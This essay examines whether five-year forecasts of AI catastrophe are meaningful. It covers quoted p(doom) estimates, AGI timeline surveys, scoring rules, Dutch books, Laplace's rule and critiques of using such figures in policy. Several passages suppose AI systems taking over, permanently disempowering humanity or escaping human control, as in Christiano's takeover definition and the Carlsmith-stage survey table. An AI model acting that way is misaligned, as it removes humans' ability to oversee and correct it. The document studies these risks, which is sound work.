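# Five-year forecasts of AI catastrophe: whether they mean anything and how to state their uncertainty

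## What a five-year forecast of AI catastrophe claims

A forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophe gives the chance that AI will cause a very large harm by a given date. The harm might be the death of every human, the death of a tenth of them, or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. AI researchers have made such forecasts for years, often with a horizon (the time between the forecast and its end date) of decades. In 2026 the horizons became much shorter, and people who build AI systems began to give figures publicly. A five-year forecast made in December 2026 runs to the end of 2031.

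The public argument started on 8 September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" in a post quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

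A day later the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate, about that figure. Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026). In the same interview Hinton also dismissed 1% as a silly figure, by the account in 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese news report. These remarks conflict less than they seem to. A person can be unable to defend 10% against 5% or 20% and still feel sure that 1% is too low. (Why 1% should be silly and 3% perhaps not is harder to say.)

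Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, objected that Hinton's usual figure of 10% to 20% rests on neither science nor research. In October, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) relayed Hinton's reply that he uses the number to convey how serious the danger is, not to predict anything. Nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. But the comparison works only if the number is roughly right, since people happily drive cars with a one-in-a-million chance of overturning. Even a figure offered purely as a warning therefore has to give some indication of how large the risk is.

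On 9 November, Paul Christiano opened a lecture in Toronto by warning of a "high risk" of AI takeover within three years. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and run things on Earth as humans do now, and a person who wanted to stop them would do about as well as one private citizen against the US military. He found it hard to say what "high" meant, but put the chance at roughly even if development goes as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow it down.

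### Arrival and catastrophe are separate claims

People who talk about the next five years usually run two claims together. One is that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The other is that a catastrophe, a very large harm, happens within the same period. Write $T$ for the arrival of transformative AI by the end of 2031 and $C$ for a catastrophe from AI by the same date. Then

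$$P(C) = P(T)\,P(C \mid T) + P(\text{not } T)\,P(C \mid \text{not } T)$$

$P(C \mid T)$ is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event assuming another has happened. The last term need not be zero, because weaker AI might still help someone make a biological weapon.

Suppose for the moment that there is no chance of catastrophe unless transformative AI arrives. Someone who gives arrival an 80% chance, and catastrophe a 5% chance if it arrives, forecasts a 4% chance of catastrophe. Someone who gives arrival 10% and catastrophe 40% if it arrives also ends up at 4%, despite disagreeing about both how likely transformative AI is to arrive and how dangerous it would be. If it did arrive in 2028, their forecasts would rise to 5% and 40%.

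In an interview a week after the lecture (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026), Christiano gave separate estimates for the arrival of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) and for AI takeover. He gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers do not slow down. He described the risk of takeover over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers go full speed ahead without precautions. If a takeover that soon requires superintelligence, and "full speed" and "not slowing" describe roughly the same world, then the chance of takeover within the year, given superintelligence within the year, is more than $0.10 / 0.33$, or about 30%. This is a much more pessimistic view of what happens after superintelligence arrives than the 10% figure alone suggests.

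The one-year and three-year figures are also reasonably consistent. A 50% risk over three years, spread evenly, is about 21% a year. Christiano expects much of the risk to come later in the period, so at full speed one would expect a first-year figure roughly between 10% and 21%.

### What "p(doom)" leaves out

"P(doom)" is the usual shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Scribner lists estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, as well as the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less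 likely than a nuclear holocaust. None of these has a date in Scribner's list. A usable forecast needs to specify an event and a date, and if the answer depends on what people do in the meantime, it also needs to state what it assumes they will do.

| Speaker | Event | By when | Condition | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | none | over 10% | VandeHei and Allen |
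| Hinton | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | none | 10% "not unreasonable" | The News International |
| Christiano | AI takeover | November 2029 | development at full speed | about 50% | Wells |
| Christiano | AI takeover | November 2027 | none | nearer 10% than 1% | Patel |
| Christiano | superintelligence | November 2027 | no slowdown | about 33% | Patel |
| Amodei | "catastrophic outcome" | no date | none | 10–25% | Scribner |
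| Musk | "doom" | no date | none | around 20% | Scribner |

Takeover and extinction are different events. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after a takeover, but he would still count it as a takeover if nobody died. Forecasts also cover different periods. Hinton's 10% estimate in September was for the next decade, while according to 凤凰网, the 10% to 20% estimate that Huang attacked covers the next few decades.

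Press reports also omit or add details. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, gave Hubinger's figure with the condition "without proper safeguards", which does not appear in the post that VandeHei and Allen quoted (it may come from a later one). The condition matters because a 10% risk without safeguards is compatible with a much lower overall risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned Christiano's comparison of 10% with 1% into a point estimate. The original wording sounds more like a claim about the order of magnitude, which would probably be consistent with 5% or 15%.

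Christiano's starkest remark in Toronto was that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The remark covers a whole lifetime, not three years, and the most likely of many causes can have a probability well under one half. Gibbs (2026) applied the remark to the reader in the headline *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. Wells summarised the lecture as a claim that AI will probably kill most of us, which does not follow from the remark.

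Deriving a five-year forecast of catastrophe from these statements requires an extra assumption. If the risk behind Hubinger's 10% is the same every year, the five-year risk is $1 - \sqrt{0.9}$, or about 5%. If superintelligence is close and most of the danger comes in the first few years after it, nearly all of the 10% could fall before 2032. Published figures for 2030 range from under 0.5% to over 20%, but they refer to very different events.

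### When people expect transformative AI

Few surveys ask about transformative AI by name, so each date below comes with the criterion its survey used. The broadest recent evidence is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

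The panel forecast whether and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

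The 2050 date depends on a condition that is easy to leave out. Including it gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 50% by around 2057. These figures are rough because they are based on medians across many people. The implied chance by the end of 2031 must be below 20%.

The same panel seems to expect a larger impact from AI when asked a different question. LEAP asked how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a scale where Level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, the top of the scale. If transformative AI begins at about Level 9, these forecasts imply a 35% chance of it by 2040.

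Others expect it much sooner. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), his forecast was AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He reasons that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that automated research will then fit many years of progress into one.

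Two weeks later Patel hosted a debate between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Both estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20%, and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which shows that a forecast can combine a late median with a sizeable early risk. Both debaters thought that either probability was high enough to require a plan.

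Differences in wording may account for some of this spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a 69-year gap produced by changing the question. But definitions cannot explain why Patel and the LEAP experts differ, because Patel sets a higher bar and still gives an earlier date. Timing may explain some of that difference, since the panel answered in the spring and Patel changed position over the three months to November, after watching AI's progress in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

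### The vocabulary of forecasting, and two ways to score

All of these figures are subjective probabilities, numbers from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects an event given what they know. A forecaster normally starts from a base rate, which is how often the outcome has occurred in a reference class, the past cases the forecaster considers similar enough. An insurer pricing fire cover for a wooden house, for example, counts fires in wooden houses. For AI, the estimate depends mostly on which class the forecaster chooses. No new technology has caused human extinction, but some encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one have ended in extinction. Hinton told the BBC that humans have never created beings that may soon be smarter than themselves, which amounts to denying that any class fits.

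Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability should happen. Checking calibration takes many resolved questions, meaning ones whose outcomes are known, so Hubinger's forecast on its own can be neither well nor badly calibrated. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. To deal with vague expert forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and waited. Harford (2026) points out in *The problem with P(doom)* that waiting does not work well as a test when the forecast is that everyone will die.

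For questions that do resolve, a scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a grade. Let $p$ be the stated probability, and let $o$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

and forecasters average it over all their questions. Lower is better, and saying 50% to everything earns 0.25. Suppose one forecaster gives 10%, and another 1%, to an AI-caused power cut of a certain size by the end of 2027. If no such power cut happens, they score 0.01 and 0.0001. If it does, they score 0.81 and 0.98.

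The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$L = -\ln p \ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad L = -\ln(1 - p) \ \text{ if it does not}$$

Lower scores are again better. The same two forecasters score 0.105 and 0.010 if there is no power cut, and 2.30 and 4.61 if there is one. So when a rare event occurs, the logarithmic score separates a 10% forecast from a 1% forecast much more than the Brier score does. It also has no upper limit, so a forecaster who says 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens.

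Under both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes $q$ but announces $p$ expects a Brier score of $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$. The slope of that expression in $p$ is $2(p - q)$, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at $p = q$. Exaggerating to get attention worsens a forecaster's expected score, provided that someone eventually scores the forecast.

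### Four positions

Some people would give a probability because anyone deciding what to do about AI already acts on some degree of belief, and stating it as a number makes it easier to correct. Others distrust such a probability because, without a base rate or a track record, it makes a gut feeling seem authoritative, and they think policy should not rely on that. A safety engineer would calculate the probability from a failure model, listing the failures that could combine into a catastrophe and estimating the chance of each. Those who prefer ranges and scenarios to a single number would look for plans that work across many possible futures, which is close to what Sarma and colleagues recommend to governments.

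People disagree most deeply about whether a probability means anything when there are no past cases to count. Their other disagreements are more open to evidence. A forecast for 2031 might be more accurate than one for 2050, or we might only be able to check it sooner, and people read the record of earlier AI forecasts differently. They also disagree about whether success at forecasting small harms, such as a thousand deaths, is any reason to trust a forecaster about a billion deaths. Published risk estimates cover very different events, so people disagree about how much the estimates actually conflict. They also disagree about whether an honest forecaster should say "10%", "between 1% and 30%", or only that a catastrophe could happen.

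## The case for giving a probability without a precedent

The argument starts from a definition of probability that doesn't require past cases. In the 1920s the economist John Maynard Keynes held that most probabilities have no numerical value. The philosopher Frank Ramsey disagreed, and in 1926 he proposed measuring how strongly a person believes something by the odds at which they would bet on it. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached much the same idea. Skyrms's *Coherence* presents de Finetti's version, in which a person's probability for an event is the value to them, in pounds of gold, of a contract that pays one pound if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who values the contract at a tenth of a pound gives the event a 10% probability, whether or not anything like it has happened before.

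### Why the odds have to fit together

The definition allows any price for a single contract. The constraint comes from holding several at once, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. Suppose a bet has stake $S$ and price $qS$, so the buyer gains $S - qS$ if the event happens and loses $qS$ if it does not. To a buyer who believes in the event to degree $p$, the bet has an expected value of

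$$p(S - qS) + (1-p)(-qS) = S(p - q)$$

which is zero when $q = p$. At that price the buyer should be equally willing to take either side.

The Dutch book theorem says that if the prices at which a person will buy and sell bets break the rules of probability, someone can combine bets at those prices so that the person loses money whatever happens. One rule is that if two events cannot both happen, the probability of one or the other is the sum of their probabilities. Suppose the first AI catastrophe before 2032, if there is one, comes either from an AI system acting on its own or from people misusing AI, but not both. Someone gives the first a probability of 10%, the second 5%, and "either" only 8%. A bookmaker sells this person a $100 ticket on each cause, for $10 and $5, and buys from them a $100 ticket on "either" for $8. The person pays $15 and receives $8, and any payouts cancel out,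 so they lose $7 whether or not there is a catastrophe.

| Outcome | Collects on the two tickets | Pays on "either" | Net, after prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts on its own | $100 | $100 | −$7 |
| People misuse AI | $100 | $100 | −$7 |
| No catastrophe | $0 | $0 | −$7 |

A person with incoherent odds (odds that break the rules) can refuse the bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this, and adds that a bookmaker who took the other side of every bet would give the same person a certain profit. So the problem with incoherent odds cannot be that they cost people money. Ramsey and de Finetti understood incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and this version of the argument is stronger. The pair of tickets pays out in the same circumstances as the ticket on "either", so valuing one at $15 and the other at $8 is a mistake even if nobody ever trades.

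Extinction raises a further problem for the betting definition, because a contract that pays out if everyone dies is worth nothing to its holder, however likely extinction is. But a forecaster can compare likelihoods without a bet. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, ten of them black. The forecaster can consider whether AI is more likely to kill everyone by the end of 2031 than a blind draw is to produce a black ball. If they think the draw is more likely to do so, their probability of extinction from AI by that date is below 10%, and they can narrow it further by repeating the comparison with fewer black balls.

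### What a number adds to a word

The blogger Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that numbers can distinguish likelihoods that ordinary phrases lump together. Nobody objects if an engineer who has studied the rockets says people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. But reaching Pluto by then is also very unlikely, and so is reaching the Andromeda galaxy, which would take new physics. Without numbers, the engineer has to invent a phrase for each level of likelihood and hope that listeners rank the phrases the same way. The difference can matter for decisions, since a space agency might act differently at 5% than at 25%, and "unlikely" covers both.

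Critics answer that a percentage implies knowledge that nobody has. Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows about them. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a weighted coin if you have no idea which side it favors. This seems right as an account of what the number means, but a decision-maker would also want to know how much is known about the outcomes, which the number alone doesn't show. After ten heads in a row, for example, the chance of heads on the next flip is still 50% for the fair coin but should be around 90% for the weighted one.

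Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record. If they give a president a 17% chance of being impeached, that figure is more useful than an arbitrary one such as 38%. They will update it sensibly as news arrives, and a trader who relied on their figures would do better over time than one who picked numbers at random. Anyone who objects to calling the figure a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. The example shows that people can produce useful numbers for events that happen only once. Alexander grants that probabilities about AI are more "lightly held" than those about impeachment, and a good record on politics may not carry over to catastrophes.

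Molly Hickman, who defended such forecasts while working at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that people can follow a number over time. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Its community's forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, press commentary and official statements ranged from a flat no to "probably won't" to "distinct possibility", and it was hard to tell from them whether the danger was growing.

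Numbers also make it easier to see why two people disagree. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk to one in a thousand. A worried forecaster who puts the risk at 10%, and already gives the attack an 80% chance, would raise it only to 10.2%.

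The sceptic's figures are incoherent. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it, already comes to one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total risk of one in a million. Someone who would really be that alarmed by the attack should give a higher figure today. Nobody would have noticed the inconsistency if the sceptic had said "negligible" and "concerning" instead of giving figures.

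### The number inside a decision

Defenders also argue that people who refuse to give a probability still make decisions that imply one. Suppose a government is considering a $1 billion programme that would halve the chance of an AI catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If $p$ is the chance of the catastrophe without the programme, the expected saving is $0.5 \times p \times \$1{,}000$ billion, which exceeds the programme's cost when $p$ is above 0.2%. A minister who accepts these figures, cares only about expected cost and turns the programme down is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%, even if the minister says the risk can't be known.

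People often take a little too much from this argument. The decision shows only which side of a threshold the minister's estimate is on, and a minister who funds the programme might put the risk at 0.3% or 30%. A minister who turns it down might also doubt that the programme would halve the risk, or might have a policy of not going by expected cost when the probabilities are this uncertain. The threshold is still useful, because judging whether the risk is above 0.2% is much easier than estimating the risk itself, and someone who refuses to make that judgement still has to decide whether to sign.

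### Counting the quiet years

So far the case says that a number is meaningful and useful, but not where to get one. When an event has never happened, a forecaster can start by counting the years in which it did not. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of the event, and begins by taking every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ quiet years, the chance that the next year is quiet too is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. If it is, $n$ goes up by one, so the chance of $k$ more quiet years in a row is

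$$\frac{n+1}{n+2} \times \frac{n+2}{n+3} \times \dots \times \frac{n+k}{n+k+1} = \frac{n+1}{n+k+1}$$

because everything in between cancels. The chance of at least one event in the next $k$ years is therefore

$$\frac{k}{n+k+1}$$

For the five years to the end of 2031, someone who thinks that only the past decade of AI is relevant has $n = 10$ and gets $5/16$, or 31%. Someone who starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, has $n = 70$ and gets $5/76$, or 7%. They agree on every fact about AI and differ only in when they start counting. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, found the same problem when he applied the rule to the arrival of AGI by 2036. Counting up to 2020 gave 7% from a start in 1800, 20% from 1956 and 43% from 2000.

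The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a trial. *A toy model for technological existential risk* counts technologies instead of years, as balls drawn from an urn in which a black ball means catastrophe. After 100 harmless technologies, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of $1/102$, or about 1%. That figure has no date attached, and it treats AI as a typical technology. (If a black ball means extinction, the clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody could have recorded any other.)

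Forecasters have a reply. The rule is so sensitive to the starting date because it makes the event 50% likely in the very first year, as *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* points out. For AGI, Davidson calculates that this implies a 91% chance of success within the first ten years of trying, or 99% if each month counts as a trial. Nobody believes this about a hard research project. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, offer a correction for events spread over time. Davidson's remedy is to choose a lower chance for the first year, based on several reference classes. If that chance is $1/N$, the simplest version of his method changes the formula to

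$$\frac{k}{N+n+k-1}$$

which is Laplace's rule again when $N = 2$. For AGI, Davidson looked at classes such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and technologies that transformed work and society. He settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Here are the results for the next five years:

| Chance in the first year | After 10 quiet years | After 70 quiet years |
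|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 31% | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The starting date now hardly matters. Davidson handles the remaining doubt about it by spreading weight over several dates, with 85% on 1956 and 15% on 2000 in his central case. He then shifts weight towards the versions of the model that gave a higher probability to AGI not having arrived yet. He also assigns 10% to AGI being impossible. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

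This deals with the objection about starting dates, but the answer now depends on the first-year chance, and Davidson's preferred range for that spans a factor of ten. This is still progress, because history offers some evidence of how often ambitious technologies succeed, while nothing supports a 50% chance in year one. The method is harder to justify when the event is a catastrophe, because critics deny that any suitable reference class exists.

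### From a starting figure to a forecast

These starting figures use almost no information about AI except that AGI has not arrived. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AGI is. He thought this probably made his near-term results too high, since the AI systems of the time fell far short of AGI. By December 2026, the same omission probably makes them too low.

De Finetti thought that a forecaster should let the particulars of a case outweigh the usual pattern. His example is a new business that will probably face very different conditions from similar existing ones. Anyone drawing up its budget would rely on the conditions that seem likely, even if they are unusual. He wrote that the reasons for such a judgement "do not need to derive from a precise positive criterion".

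A forecaster can at least work out how strong the evidence would need to be. Updating on new evidence means multiplying the odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, the claim might be that transformative AI, treated here as the same milestone as AGI, will arrive by the end of 2031. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300 and 70 years without its arrival, the starting probability is 1.3%, or odds of about 1 to 74. Getting to 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, takes evidence about 32 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Arguing about whether the progress in mathematics that changed Dwarkesh Patel's mind is evidence of that strength seems better than arguing about whether 30% feels right.

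Arrival is only one part of the forecast. Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving within five years, catastrophe a 3% chance in that period if it arrives, and a 0.1% chance if it does not. The total is

$$0.30 \times 0.03 + 0.70 \times 0.001 = 0.0097$$

or about 1%. If the chance of catastrophe given arrival is 30% instead of 3%, the total is about 9%. The table below keeps the 0.1% fixed and varies the other two figures.

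| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Total, if catastrophe given arrival is 3% | Total, if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 3% |
| 30% | 1% | 9% |
| 60% | 2% | 18% |
| 90% | 3% | 27% |

Evidence about when such AI will arrive only moves the forecast up or down a column, while choosing between columns requires evidence about how dangerous the AI would be. AI that arrives early might be more dangerous because there would be less time for safety work, but that is also a claim about danger and needs separate evidence.

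Forecasters often estimate the danger from AGI, if it arrives, by splitting it into stages. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert, using stages from a 2021 model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Each figure below is the average answer, assuming that people have invented AGI and that every earlier stage has happened.

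| Stage | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI gets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| This grows until AGI permanently disempowers roughly everyone | 57.0% |
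| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying these gives 18.7%, while respondents' average direct estimate of the overall chance was 23.2%. For the self-described experts, the product was 29.6% and the direct estimate was 39.1%. The direct estimates therefore seem roughly consistent with the answers on the stages, but this is weak evidence that either is accurate, because the same people gave both. None of these figures can replace the 3% in the five-year calculation, because the survey set no deadline for the catastrophe.

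The last step is to combine the result with other people's estimates, and the method makes a big difference. Suppose three forecasters say 1%, 5% and 30%. Their plain average is 12%. If they convert their figures to odds, multiply the odds together and take the cube root, they get about 6%, because this method gives very low estimates more weight than a plain average does. The choice matters even more in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which works with the spread of the answers instead of their averages and reaches a best estimate of about 1.6%. Combining estimates helps less when the forecasters have all read the same few arguments, because their errors will tend to be in the same direction.

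### Coherent and badly wrong

If a forecaster's odds obey the rules of probability, nobody can assemble a finite set of bets that is certain to lose the forecaster money. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved this result, the converse of the Dutch book theorem, in 1955. Odds that obey the rules are called coherent, but they can still be foolish. Someone in a desert who gives rain a 90% chance every morning, and dry weather 10%, is coherent but will lose money almost every day by betting at those odds. Likewise, 0.001% and 90% are both coherent forecasts of AI catastrophe if the forecaster's other beliefs are consistent with them.

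People with coherent probabilities can also still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Suppose one person gives catastrophe a 0.001% chance if transformative AI arrives and another gives it 30%, and both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The first should move to 0.01% and the second to 81%. They would probably converge given enough evidence, but five years may be too short to get it.

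So something besides coherence has to make a probability worth acting on. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that it is calibration. Suppose we group events by how much they matter to a person, and within each group the person's probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. Höltgen shows that choosing the option with the highest expected benefit then brings the most total benefit.

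Höltgen's argument that every probability, even for dice, depends on a choice about what to consider supports the defenders of one-off forecasts. When doctors told Angelina Jolie she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they had presumably classed her as a woman with a particular gene mutation, and a different class would have given a different figure. So having to choose a reference class cannot by itself make a forecast about AI meaningless. But the doctors had enough data on women with that mutation to believe the frequency of breast cancer among them was stable.

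Calibration is harder to achieve for a catastrophe, because few other events matter as much. If human extinction is in a group of its own, the forecast probability can match the number of events, which is zero or one, only if the forecaster said 0% or 100%. Höltgen shows that approximate calibration over events of roughly equal importance gives approximately the same benefit as exact calibration, so a forecaster could group AI catastrophe with nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If the forecasts for these are 10%, 2% and 3%, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.15. If none happens, the forecaster is off by 0.15, while someone who gave each of them 0.1% is off by only 0.003, even if the first forecaster was right about the risks.

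## The case that these probabilities are too unreliable for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe, because nobody has shown that the figures are reliable. They largely agree with Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. They also don't object to researchers forecasting extinction from AI, and they think the results may help companies and other private decision-makers.

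Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability shouldn't be trusted just because it is a number. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence. But people tend to trust any risk stated as a percentage, because most of the probabilities they see, such as an insurer's, come from a tested method. Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right: past frequencies, a theory, or the forecaster's judgement. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

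### Frequency, theory and judgement

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. The estimate depends on which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change it by only 20% or so, which is good enough for insurance. Comparable cases are harder to choose for political events. A Greek exit from the eurozone, for instance, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For extinction from AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

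They concede that no reference class is ever exactly right, so AI differs from car insurance only in degree, but the difference is large. Counting from 1956, varying the first-year chance across Davidson's range changes the five-year chance of AGI by a factor of six, even though history is a better guide to when AGI arrives than to how dangerous it is.

A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They can use these to work out how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, and extend the relationship to larger impacts. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics indicate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Combining the two results gives the chance of a catastrophic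 impact.

For AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it. Some forecasters have assumed that AGI needs about as many computations as a human brain performs, and then estimated that number. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions far shakier than the ones about asteroids. The assumptions also don't address loss of control.

Plenty of data without a theory is not enough either. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a power law, meaning that the chance of an attack killing at least $x$ people is roughly proportional to $x^{-a}$ for some fixed $a$. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, a figure titotal advises nobody to take seriously.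 The data cover about three powers of ten, and the extrapolation runs for seven more. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Over seven powers of ten, that difference changes the answer by a factor of

$$10^{7 \times 1.5} \approx 3 \times 10^{10}$$

or about 30 billion.

But titotal also points out that nobody can reliably estimate the chance that people would deflect an asteroid. So even the best-understood risk depends partly on human behaviour that nobody can estimate well, and the risk from AI depends mostly on such behaviour.

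The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's judgement still has to draw on past cases or a theory, and that calling the result subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining it. They looked at the reasons forecasters gave in a 2022 tournament on existential risk, where some estimates differed by a factor of more than 100. Forecasters suggested that AI might persuade operators to hand over critical systems, or that it might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Few people would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced an alien landing, so a good track record in one field may not be enough to justify an unexplained forecast in another.

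The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, applied this argument to Hubinger's figure of over 10%, which she called "a hunch with a percent sign". She also gave his deadline as 2030 instead of 2036. Hinton more or less agrees about his own estimate. Scribner quotes him telling CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Shendruk goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor by calling the prediction meaningless, but a hunch can have a clear meaning and still be a poor basis for a law.

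Narayanan and Kapoor also write that forecasters have no special knowledge or evidence that makes their hunches better than anyone else's. This seems too strong, especially now. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he started the post again partly because he had not known the more disturbing details of an AI-powered hack of the company Hugging Face. Someone who has studied incidents like this knows something relevant that others don't, although turning that knowledge into a percentage is still guesswork.

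### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from legitimacy applies even if the forecasts are accurate. A government that limits people's freedom must explain why, and it should not rely on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If it bans the release of open models, which anyone can download and run, the companies and users who lose out will ask for a reason. Citing a 5% forecast of catastrophe does not answer them unless the forecasters can explain the number.

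Narayanan and Kapoor returned to this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They cite the fight over California's AI safety bill. Some companies opposed it to protect their interests, but in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many scholars opposed it because they didn't share the premises used to justify it. This is their impression of their own side, so it is only modest evidence that the public cares about justification.

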